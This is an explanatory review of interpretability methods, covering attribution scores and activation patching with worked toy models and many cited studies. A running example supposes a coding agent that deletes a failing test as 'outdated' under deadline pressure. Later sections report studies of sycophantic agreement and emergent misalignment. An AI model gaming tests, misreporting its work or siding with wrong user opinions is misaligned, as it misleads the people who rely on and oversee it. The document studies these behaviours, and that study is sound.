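With one feature, completeness requires the score to be f(1) − f(0), which is 1 in all three rows. Yet a small increase in x raises the output of one function, lowers that of another and leaves the third unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same construction works for any pair of behaviours near the input that a user might want to tell apart, at any input and with any number of features. Models that behave identically near the input can also get different scores.

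Suppose an investigator uses a rule to decide, from the score alone, whether increasing a feature lowers the output. The rule's sensitivity is the chance that it is right when the output falls, and its specificity is the chance that it is right when the output rises, both measured on the model where the rule does worst. A coin flip gets 50% on each, and always answering "it falls" gets 100% and 0%. For methods covered by the theorem, "no better than random guessing" means that no rule's sensitivity and specificity can add up to more than 100%.

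The plain gradient is not complete, and the theorem doesn't cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a rule based on the gradient is always right for small enough changes. In the table, the slopes at x = 1 are 1, 0 and −2.

The theorem concerns the worst model in a large class, and training may produce better-behaved ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a very simple family of functions and a set of trained networks. For functions of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random, they show that under a suitable baseline the score has the wrong sign in between 25% and 50% of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 examples per network, they moved single features by up to 10% of their range in either direction and checked whether the scores predicted the result. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance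 in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to chance on images.

The experiments used small networks and concerned nearby changes to numerical features, but an investigator studying a prompt usually wants to know what happens when a feature is removed altogether. The theorem doesn't directly address removal. The two-unit comparison does, since it shows that a score of 0.5 is compatible with an effect of either 0 or −1.

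### Explanations of random networks

Experiments on image classifiers had already raised doubts about gradient scores. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps of important pixels. A map that explains what the network has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced.

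Randomizing the weights in the network's layers changed the plain gradient's maps. The maps from Guided BackProp, a variant that discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, did not change, however many layers were randomized. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were in between. Their maps of a bird still looked like a bird after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the signs of the scores were scrambled. The rank correlation with the original scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, while the correlation between absolute values stayed high.

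The bird remains visible because these methods multiply the gradient by the image, or by the image's difference from the baseline. With a white digit on a black background, the background scores zero whatever the gradients are, so the digit's outline remains. In a related test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of the digit, and the researchers warn that an analyst could mistake the integrated gradients map for a legitimate one.

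*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the outcome of the check depends on the images. It uses pictures with two objects, only one of which determines the label, and finds that Guided BackProp passes on these. This is a fair correction to the ranking of methods, but it doesn't restore confidence in judging a map by its looks, the practice that the 2018 tests mainly challenged.

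Passing the check doesn't establish much either. It shows only that the scores depend on the weights, which is also true of the zero slopes in the two-unit model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparison with a random network as a routine control for attribution and other methods. It also lists the separate error of measuring a quantity other than the one the claim is about. Comparison with a random network would not expose that error in the three-function table, where every score is correct and only the inference about nearby changes fails.

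### Looking for a cue that nobody has named

Safety investigators often hope that attributions will reveal a cause they had not thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this with classifiers they had deliberately made defective. They added a cue to the training images of one class, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of children's hands, a striped pattern or a blurred background. A model counted as defective if adding the cue switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time. For a normal model, the figure was below 10%.

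They then measured how closely each map matched an ideal map that highlighted only the cue, using a similarity scale on which unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. On hand X-rays with the tag, the defective model's maps scored 0.65 for the gradient, 0.67 for integrated gradients and 0.81 for Guided BackProp. So the methods point to a visible cue when the image contains one.

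The maps also highlight the tag when the model ignores it. On the same tagged X-rays, the normal model's maps scored 0.56, 0.46 and 0.61. An investigator who saw one of these maps would probably report a dependence on the tag that doesn't exist. No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

In the 2022 study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, also rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who did not know about the possible cues gave the defective model a median rating of 4 when they saw no explanation, and only one point lower when they saw gradient-based maps averaged over noisy copies of the image. Participants who were told about the cues and saw the same maps also gave it a median of 3. The only group that rejected the defective model, with a median of 2, knew about the cues and had a tool that tests a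 concept chosen by the user.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes another way to measure whether an explanation can expose an unknown cue, and argues that some explanations may be effective. The false alarms are still a problem for anyone who treats a highlighted cue as a finding.

### Tests on language models

Language models pose a difficulty that image classifiers don't, because each token they write becomes part of the input for the next. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) applied integrated gradients to a model's short answers to 120 factual questions. The question received 25% of the total attribution, the system prompt 10%, and the model's own earlier tokens 29%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to the token that marks the start of the text.

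Nguyen describes how an attribution map can mislead someone investigating a false statement in a summary. The map explains only the choice of the next token, not which part of the source document led to the false statement. If the map shows high scores on the words the model had just written and low scores on the source, the investigator may wrongly conclude that the source played no part. Excluding the model's own tokens from the scores also changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens, replacing about half of the top five.

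The exclusion causes a problem in the case of the coding agent. Suppose that "This ships tonight" in the prompt leads the agent to write "The failing test is outdated", and that this sentence then leads it to delete the test. If the investigator holds the agent's sentence fixed, the attribution omits the route through which the prompt acted. If the agent's sentence can receive a score, it may get most of the total. In both cases, the investigator could underestimate the prompt's effect.

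The ranking of prompt tokens also depends on which number the investigator differentiates. Nguyen compared scores based on the chosen token's logit, probability and log probability, and found rank correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62 between them. Different attribution methods disagree to a similar degree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5.

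Completeness can fail in large models as well. The model in Nguyen's experiments is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. When the router switches sub-networks along the path from the baseline, the output jumps, and the gradients don't capture the jump. The scores missed their required total by a median of 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Keeping the router's choices fixed reduced the gap to 17% at 200 steps. Nguyen notes that integrated gradients is therefore not complete on this model, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to it there. However, losing completeness also removes a main reason for using the method.

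Other studies test directly whether scores predict the effect of changes. A deletion test removes the highest-scoring tokens and records how much less likely the original answer becomes. An infidelity test, which *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* also uses, perturbs the input at random and compares the actual changes in output with those the scores predict.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, removed random sets of words or sentences and checked whether the sum of their attribution scores predicted the change in the answer's probability. In two instruction-following models and one that reasons step by step before answering, gradient size predicted these changes consistently less accurately than scores fitted to the results of actual removals. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) hid the top-scoring tokens from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct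 and found that every method it compared with its own, including gradient methods, got sharply worse on film reviews, where many words each carry a little of the sentiment.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests attribution scores against a known answer. It uses 100 pairs of texts that differ by one small edit, and checks whether the sparse autoencoder latents (learned directions in the model's activations) that the edit affected score higher than randomly chosen ones. After insertions, SHAP and integrated gradients ranked an affected latent above a random one 79% of the time. An investigator who wants to know what would have happened without a sentence is asking about a removal, and after removals the figure was 51% to 52%, barely better than chance.

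These tests also have weaknesses. Some keep each token with a probability that depends on its score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method with larger average scores then keeps more of the text, and may look more accurate for that reason alone. Another weakness is that Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure the probability of the original wording, so an agent that still deletes the test but describes it differently would count as having changed.

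### Scores as a list of suspects

Input attributions are most useful for deciding what to test. A long prompt may have hundreds of sentences, and testing each one takes many runs if the model samples its output. Testing the highest-ranked sentences first saves work if the ranking is better than chance, even if the scores are poor estimates of each sentence's effect.

There is decent evidence that attribution scores are useful for finding candidates even when the method violates its own completeness axiom. On the same mixture-of-experts model where completeness failed, Nguyen found that the ranking beat random orderings for 91% of target tokens in the deletion test and 78% in an insertion test, which restores tokens in order of their scores. The size of the completeness error was at most weakly related to how well the ranking did.

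The theorem also does not rule out methods fitted to a stated task. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define the task as predicting the effect of removing part of the input. Their method uses attention weights, which record how strongly each attention head draws on each earlier token. It learns how much each head should count from 2,000 training examples with 32 random removals each, or about 64,000 runs. Scoring a new prompt then takes less time than one run of the model. The scores were about as accurate as those from methods that make dozens of removals for every new prompt.

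The theorem doesn't rule this out, because fitted scores don't have to add up to the difference from a baseline. But each feature still gets a single number. A linear fit to the four possible cases of the two-unit model again gives each unit 0.5, so it can't show that removing either unit alone would have no effect.

### Editing the input and running the model again

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeatedly changing the input and rerunning the model lets us answer questions that we can't answer from complete and linear scores, as long as the output doesn't change too abruptly. For a model whose output changes by no more than its input does, their formula gives the chance of detecting that a 5% change in one feature can move the output by 1%. With five randomly chosen values, that chance is 92%, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features vary together,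 and with ten features, a 90% chance takes about 20,000 runs.

Investigators who already suspect a particular cue can avoid most of that search. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model proposed superficial cues, such as a negation in the second sentence, and a statistical filter kept ten that were associated with one of the answers in the training data. Another model then rewrote examples to remove each cue while preserving the meaning, and the researchers ran the classifiers on both versions.

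Removing the cue lowered the probability of the associated answer for nine of the ten cues in one classifier, BERT, and for six in another, RoBERTa. Neither classifier relied on the cue that combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though the odds of the associated answer in the training data were ten times as high when this cue was present. Someone who looked only at the data would have ranked this cue high.

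In two datasets for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the same procedure showed no effect for any of the 13 cues it could test, even though the cues were strongly associated with the labels.

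## Activation patching as an intervention

Editing a prompt and rerunning the model shows whether the edit matters, but not which parts of the network respond to it. Activation patching makes the change inside the network instead. A researcher copies an activation from one run into another, lets the rest of the network compute as usual, and measures the effect on the output, which a gradient score only predicts.

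### Three runs of one model

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe a procedure with three runs:

1. Pick two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" (Paris) and "The Colosseum is in" (Rome).
2. Run the model on the first prompt and store its activations. This is the clean run.
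3. Run it on the second prompt and record the output. This is the corrupted run.
4. Run it on the second prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with its value from the clean run. Later layers then compute from the altered sum.
5. Compare this output with that of the corrupted run, and repeat step 4 for the next head.

The two prompts need the same number of tokens, because the researcher replaces activations position by position. In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) studied how models tell causes from contrasts, using pairs of equal length built around "so … able" and "yet … unable".

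The usual measure is the logit difference, LD, which is the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted answer. The effect of a patch is

LD(patched) − LD(corrupted),

and the normalised effect divides this by LD(clean) − LD(corrupted). If LD is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is 6 and the normalised effect is 0.75. A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer.

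These values are not shares of a whole, because patching any one of several components can be enough to change a model's answer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro took a network that recognises sounds and copied the output of its first feed-forward block from a run on a recording of a vacuum cleaner into a run on a recording of rain. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed its answer. Patching the second or the third block alone also changed the answer.

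The choice of prompts determines which parts of a model patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that process the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation finds the parts that process the language. A part that computes the same thing in both runs shows no effect, even if the model depends on it. If an investigator compares "This ships tonight" with a neutral sentence, patching could find the parts of the coding agent that respond to the deadline, but not those that enable it to delete files.

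### Noising and denoising

Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run and tests which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run and tests which are necessary for the behaviour. When the behaviour is a fault, the names seem reversed, because the clean run is the one that shows the fault.

In the two-unit model, the clean run has *a* = *b* = 1 and the corrupted run has *a* = *b* = 0. Noising *a* is therefore the same as removing it from the observed case, and denoising *a* is the same as adding it to the baseline. As before, the results for single units reverse if we replace the "or" with an "and", so that the output is *a* × *b*.

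| Patch | Either unit is enough ("or") | Both units are necessary ("and") |
|---|---|---|
| Noising *a* | 0 | −1 |
| Noising *a* and *b* | −1 | −1 |
| Denoising *a* | +1 | 0 |
| Denoising *a* and *b* | +1 | +1 |

Noising only single units misses both causes in the "or" model, and denoising only single units misses both in the "and" model. Using both directions distinguishes the models, which the Shapley values of 0.5 could not do. Heimersheim and Nanda expect both patterns in real networks. A later head that depends on an earlier one behaves like an "and", and a pair of heads that can each do the same job behaves like an "or".

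"Sufficient" is also easy to misread. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", but only because the neuron's clean value already includes the effect of the head's output.

The same caution applies to whole layers. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) studies a model that abandons correct answers when simulated peers press it to accept a wrong one. Over 400 questions, the pressure lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.764. The researchers then restored activations from runs without pressure, one layer at a time. This had no detectable effect at layers 10 to 12, but recovered 0.289 at layer 14, 0.668 at layer 16 and almost the entire gap from layer 18 onwards. The rise between layers 12 and 18 is the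 informative part. The high values after layer 18 don't show that those layers respond to pressure, since they receive a result that earlier layers have already computed.

### Direct and indirect effects

Patching came to language models from causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause acts. In an example from Pearl, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through aspirin, the mediator. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between a prompt and an output.

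One of their prompts is "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect of the edit, as a proportional change, is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, they kept the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it takes with "man". For the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its value for "nurse".

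These effects correspond to the two directions of patching. Let Y(x, z) be the output when the prompt is x and the mediator has the value it takes under prompt z. With plain differences instead of proportions,

total effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

indirect effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

direct effect = Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted).

Denoising the mediator measures the indirect effect. Noising it lowers the output by the total effect minus the direct effect. In a linear model, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, so denoising and noising give the same number. In the "or" model, the total effect, the indirect effect through *a*, and the direct effect through *b* are all 1. In the "and" model, the total effect is 1, but the direct and indirect effects are both 0. A report that a head "mediates 60% of the effect" therefore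 doesn't imply that everything else accounts for 40%.

Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect. The separate effects of all the attention heads also summed to within about 11% of the effect of changing them together. In the smallest standard GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. These results come from particular models and prompts, so each new case needs its own check.

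An ordinary patch can affect everything downstream. Suppose head A influences the output and head B reads from A. A may act only through B, or it may act directly while B merely amplifies its signal. Patching A and B one at a time can give the same results in both cases.

Path patching isolates the effect of one path by changing only what one part of the model receives from another. To test the path from head A to head B, a researcher runs the original prompt with A's output replaced and the other heads frozen at their original values, and records what B computes. The researcher then runs the original prompt again, with A unchanged and B set to the recorded value. Any change in the output must have come through the path from A to B.

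### The indirect object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Over sentences built from 15 templates, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

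Wang and colleagues used the same templates for the corrupted runs, but with three unrelated names so that no name was the obvious answer. They first patched the direct path from each head to the output. Replacing any of three heads in layers 9 and 10 caused a large drop in the logit difference, while replacing either of two others raised it. The three helpful heads, which they called name movers, attended mainly to the position of "Mary". In a separate test, each of them promoted whatever name it was given in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

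They then worked backwards and found four earlier heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and still earlier heads that detect the repetition. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. It finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the other.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways:

- *Faithfulness.* They replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output on the three-name sentences. The remaining circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.
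- *Completeness.* If a model has two circuits joined by an "or", either one alone passes the faithfulness test. So they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and compared the results. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a deliberate search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original difference of 3.56.
- *Minimality.* For each head in the circuit, they found a situation in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the original value.

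The circuit therefore explains much of the behaviour, but not all of it. Faithfulness alone would have been a poor guide to completeness, because a smaller circuit that omitted some backup heads and the heads that lower the logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a circuit can look complete when it lacks both some helpful heads and the harmful heads that would offset them. Removing all three name movers from the model lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated.

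The circuit also led to a prediction about new prompts. If the model discards repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it less likely to choose "Mary". Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John, the figure was 0.4%. This is good evidence because it tests the explanation without patching, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

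Researchers still use the task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because GPT-2 small gets some prompts wrong and others right.

### How the set-up changes the answer

Zhang and Nanda repeated parts of this study with other settings. When they corrupted the prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", ordinary patching detected only one of the three name movers. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" to other names, almost every version of the method detected all three.

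They also compared swapping words with adding random noise to the words' embeddings, a method from a study of how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. That study had located recall mainly in the early and middle feed-forward blocks. Noise produced a peak there two to five times as high as swapping words did. Noise may push the network into states it never reaches on real text. In the indirect object task, the name movers normally give "Mary" 58% of their attention, but with noise they give 26% to "Mary" and 21% to "John".

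Other experiments replace an activation without a matched prompt, which is called ablation. The replacement may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from one random input (resample ablation). Suppose that the cues for *a* and *b* always occur together, in half of all prompts. Ablating both units in the "or" model then gives three different results:

| Replacement for both units | Average output | Effect |
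|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −1 |
| Mean (0.5 each) | 1 | 0 |
| Values from one random prompt | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Mean ablation suggests that the two units don't matter, because two halves add up to the full signal. Zero has a clear meaning in this model but is arbitrary in a real network, and Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports an argument by Lawrence Chan and colleagues that zeros and averages both move a network too far from activations that can occur, which favours resampling. With any of these replacements, ablation tests whether a model uses a concept, not how it uses it, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2025).

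The choice of output measure also affects what patching finds. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the original name had a probability of only 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 percentage points, and one of the two heads that work against the right answer went undetected. Measuring the logit difference revealed it. But a logit difference can rise simply because a patch damages the wrong answer, so it helps to check the two logits separately.

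Finally, the effect of patching a group of components together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. When Zhang and Nanda patched several neighbouring feed-forward blocks together, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times that sum. A result for a group therefore applies only to the group as a whole. Testing every component separately, however, soon takes a lot of compute. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) patched individual heads in models with up to 8 billion parameters, but could not do so at 32 billion on the available hardware.

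### Tracing why a model agrees with a wrong opinion

Sycophantic agreement, where a model drops a correct answer to side with the user, suits patching because it is easy to write matched prompts with and without the user's opinion. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice science questions. It kept the questions that the model answered correctly without a user opinion but got wrong after the user wrote, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)".

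Copying activations from the plain run into the run with the opinion is noising, because the behaviour under study is the model's agreement with that opinion. But a patch that restores the correct answer might affect the part of the model that chooses any answer, rather than something specific to opinions. Chen and colleagues therefore added a third kind of run, in which nobody states an opinion but two answer labels are swapped. The correct letter changes from D to B, for example, and the model answers with the new letter.

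Patching the last token's activations one layer at a time had almost no effect before layer 17 in the runs with swapped labels. In the runs with an opinion, it began to restore the original answer at around layer 12. Information about the opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model settles on an answer.

Patching single heads led to the same conclusion. A late head's effect in one kind of run correlated strongly with its effect in the other (0.85). For early heads the correlation was only 0.26, and some mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. Ablating a small set of these early heads removed most of the sycophancy and only slightly reduced accuracy on plain questions.

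The swapped labels make this stronger evidence than an ordinary comparison of two prompts. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) had already patched a late layer in both directions, lowering sycophancy in one and inducing it in the other. That shows the opinion's effect is present at that layer, but the layer may only be passing it on.

The early heads also mattered on open-ended trivia questions, which had no answer letters, and eight of the ten with the largest effects were the same. But in two other models, from Mistral and Google, the signal was spread over more heads. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", different heads suppressed the correct answer, so a developer who disabled the heads that carry stated opinions could easily leave that kind of sycophancy in place.

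### Wording the result

A patching experiment supports a claim about how much replacing one activation with another changes a given measure, on average, over a given set of prompts. The activation, its replacement, the measure and the prompts all belong in the claim, because changing any of them can change the size of the effect.

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They picked out five attention heads in each copy. While the copy wrote its answers, they replaced those heads' outputs with the ones the original model would have computed on the same text.

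| Training data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Five chosen heads replaced | Random heads from the same layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

For the financial model, the supported claim is that replacing the outputs of these five heads with the original model's outputs lowered the share of answers that an AI judge rated as coherent but misaligned from 50.7% to 12.5%. The test used nine prompts with 16 sampled answers each, and the 95% interval for the drop is 25.7 to 50 percentage points. The answers stayed at least as coherent as before. Replacing five random heads in the same layers didn't have this effect.

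The average drop does not establish that these five heads are *the* mechanism of misalignment, that the drop would be as large on other prompts, or what would have happened to one particular misaligned answer. The evidence that the heads are sufficient is also weaker. When Haseeb and Tahir copied the five heads' outputs into the original model, its activations moved between about a fifth and a half of the way towards those of the misaligned models, along a direction associated with misaligned answers. This change in activations does not show whether the five heads would make the original model give bad advice.

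## How patching results mislead, and the controls that help

When Wang and colleagues removed the name mover heads from GPT-2 small, other heads compensated, so an investigator who saw only the small drop in the logit difference would have concluded that the name movers were unimportant. As in this example, most patching results mislead because the researcher measures a real effect of the patch but draws the wrong conclusion from it about how the model normally works.

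### Parts that take over from others

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. It differs from the redundancy in the two-unit model, where both units are active whenever the cue is present. Suppose instead that the output is *a* + *b*, and *b* is a backup that switches on only when the cue is present and *a* is 0. In the observed case, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Setting *a* to 0 switches *b* on, so the output stays at 1. If the researcher also holds *b* at its original value of 0, the output falls to 0, and this fall is the direct effect of *a*.

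In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of each layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts. One was the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's answer. The other was the drop in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt. They expected the drop to be at least as large as the direct contribution, since later layers would also lose an input, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

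A later attention layer often compensated by contributing more than before, and late feed-forward blocks, which normally push the leading answer's logit down, pushed it down less. At the middle layers, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model showed this self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused self-repair.

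Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found self-repair after removing single attention heads, in several families of models and on ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the logit rose when they removed a head that had been raising it.

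Some of this repair comes from rescaling. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the final sum by a measure of the sum's size. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the sum makes the sum smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it enlarges everything else by 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling offsets 30% of a head's direct contribution on average.

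They suggest holding the scaling factor fixed during the test, using path patching, and not replacing activations with zeros, because zeros can change the size of the sum the most. They also think self-repair does limited damage to the search for circuits, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest and stand out even when repair hides part of their effect. Heads near the cutoff are more likely to be misclassified.

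### States the network never reaches

A patch doesn't have to replace a whole activation. Networks often spread a concept over many units, so researchers also patch along a direction, which is a weighted combination of units. If **v** is a direction of length 1, and *p* measures how far an activation extends along it, then

patched activation = old activation + (*p* of the other run − *p* of this run) × **v**.

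The rest of the activation stays unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a common way to find **v**, trains a direction until patching along it produces the desired output.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can work even if the network doesn't use the information the patch carries. For example, a network might have two units, *h*₁ and *h*₂. Unit *h*₁ is 1 when a cue is present and 0 otherwise, but no later part of the network uses it. The output equals *h*₂, which is 0 on every input, so the cue never affects the output.

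Now we patch along the direction (1, 1)/√2, from a run with the cue, whose state is (1, 0), into a run without it, whose state is (0, 0). The component along this direction is 1/√2 in the first state and 0 in the second. The patch therefore adds 1/√2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0.5, 0.5) to the second state, and the output rises to 0.5.

| Patch from (1, 0) into (0, 0) | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
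| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Along (1, −1)/√2 | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 |

The patch took the difference between the runs in *h*₁ and wrote half of it into *h*₂, which no natural input activates. An investigator who saw only the second row would wrongly conclude that the network uses the cue.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used DAS to look for a direction encoding which name comes first, in a feed-forward block that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute almost nothing. Patching the learned direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole block raised it by 8%. The weights that read the block's activations discard at least three quarters of their dimensions. When the researchers removed the discarded component from their direction, the effect shrank to 13.5%.

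In the running sum after the same layer, a learned direction passed these checks. Patching along it lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after removing the component that the name movers don't read. Patching the whole sum at that position lowered the logit difference by 123.6%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They use a three-unit network from the original paper, whose units hold (*x*, 0, *x*) and whose output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which equals *x*. The third unit carries *x* to the output. But if one removes from that unit's direction the component that does not affect the output, only 20% of the effect remains, so the test would wrongly reject this direction.

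This is a good objection to the test. In the same network, the supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine one. Rescaling the shortened directions to length 1 doesn't help tell them apart, because both then keep their full effect. Makelov and colleagues had conceded that the distinction is artificial in this network, where rotating the axes swaps the two directions. They argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

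Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 result weak, because patching the learned direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts of the circuit share the signal, so a part can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer. After repeating the search, Wu and colleagues agree with them on the main empirical point, that the feed-forward activations hold hardly any information about name position. The two groups still disagree about whether a direction that works there anyway is an illusion or just a fact about the network's geometry.

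The comparison with the whole state doesn't depend on settling this. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching all of it. A part's effect can therefore exceed the whole state's only if the rest of the state pushes the output in the opposite direction, as in the last two rows of the table (0.5 and −0.5). DAS usually looks for the direction that makes the target answer most likely, which favours parts with inflated effects.

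In one test on film reviews, patching a learned direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Changing only the training goal, from producing the largest effect to matching the effect of replacing the whole input, removed most of the excess across fourteen models. This result undermines some published rankings that treat a larger effect as better evidence that a method has found the concept.

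### How common the problem is

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that several common intervention methods produce activations unlike those from real inputs. Patching single units can also do this. For example, if all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

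Such a state may be harmless. If the unusual part doesn't affect later layers, or if they respond only to whether a value is positive, the output is the same as for a natural state. But the state may also activate a hidden pathway. In one of the paper's small networks, adding the average difference between two classes moves an input into the other class by activating a unit that is inactive on every natural input.

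Grant and colleagues stress that the harm from an unnatural patched state depends on the claim. The state needs to be natural if the claim is about how the model decides, but not if a developer only wants to know whether the patch changes the answer.

To test whether researchers can detect the harmful cases, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which successful patches had depended on them. On a task about pronouns, a patched activation's distance from natural ones was a poor warning sign of this dependence. Two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Patches that worked through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than the others did.

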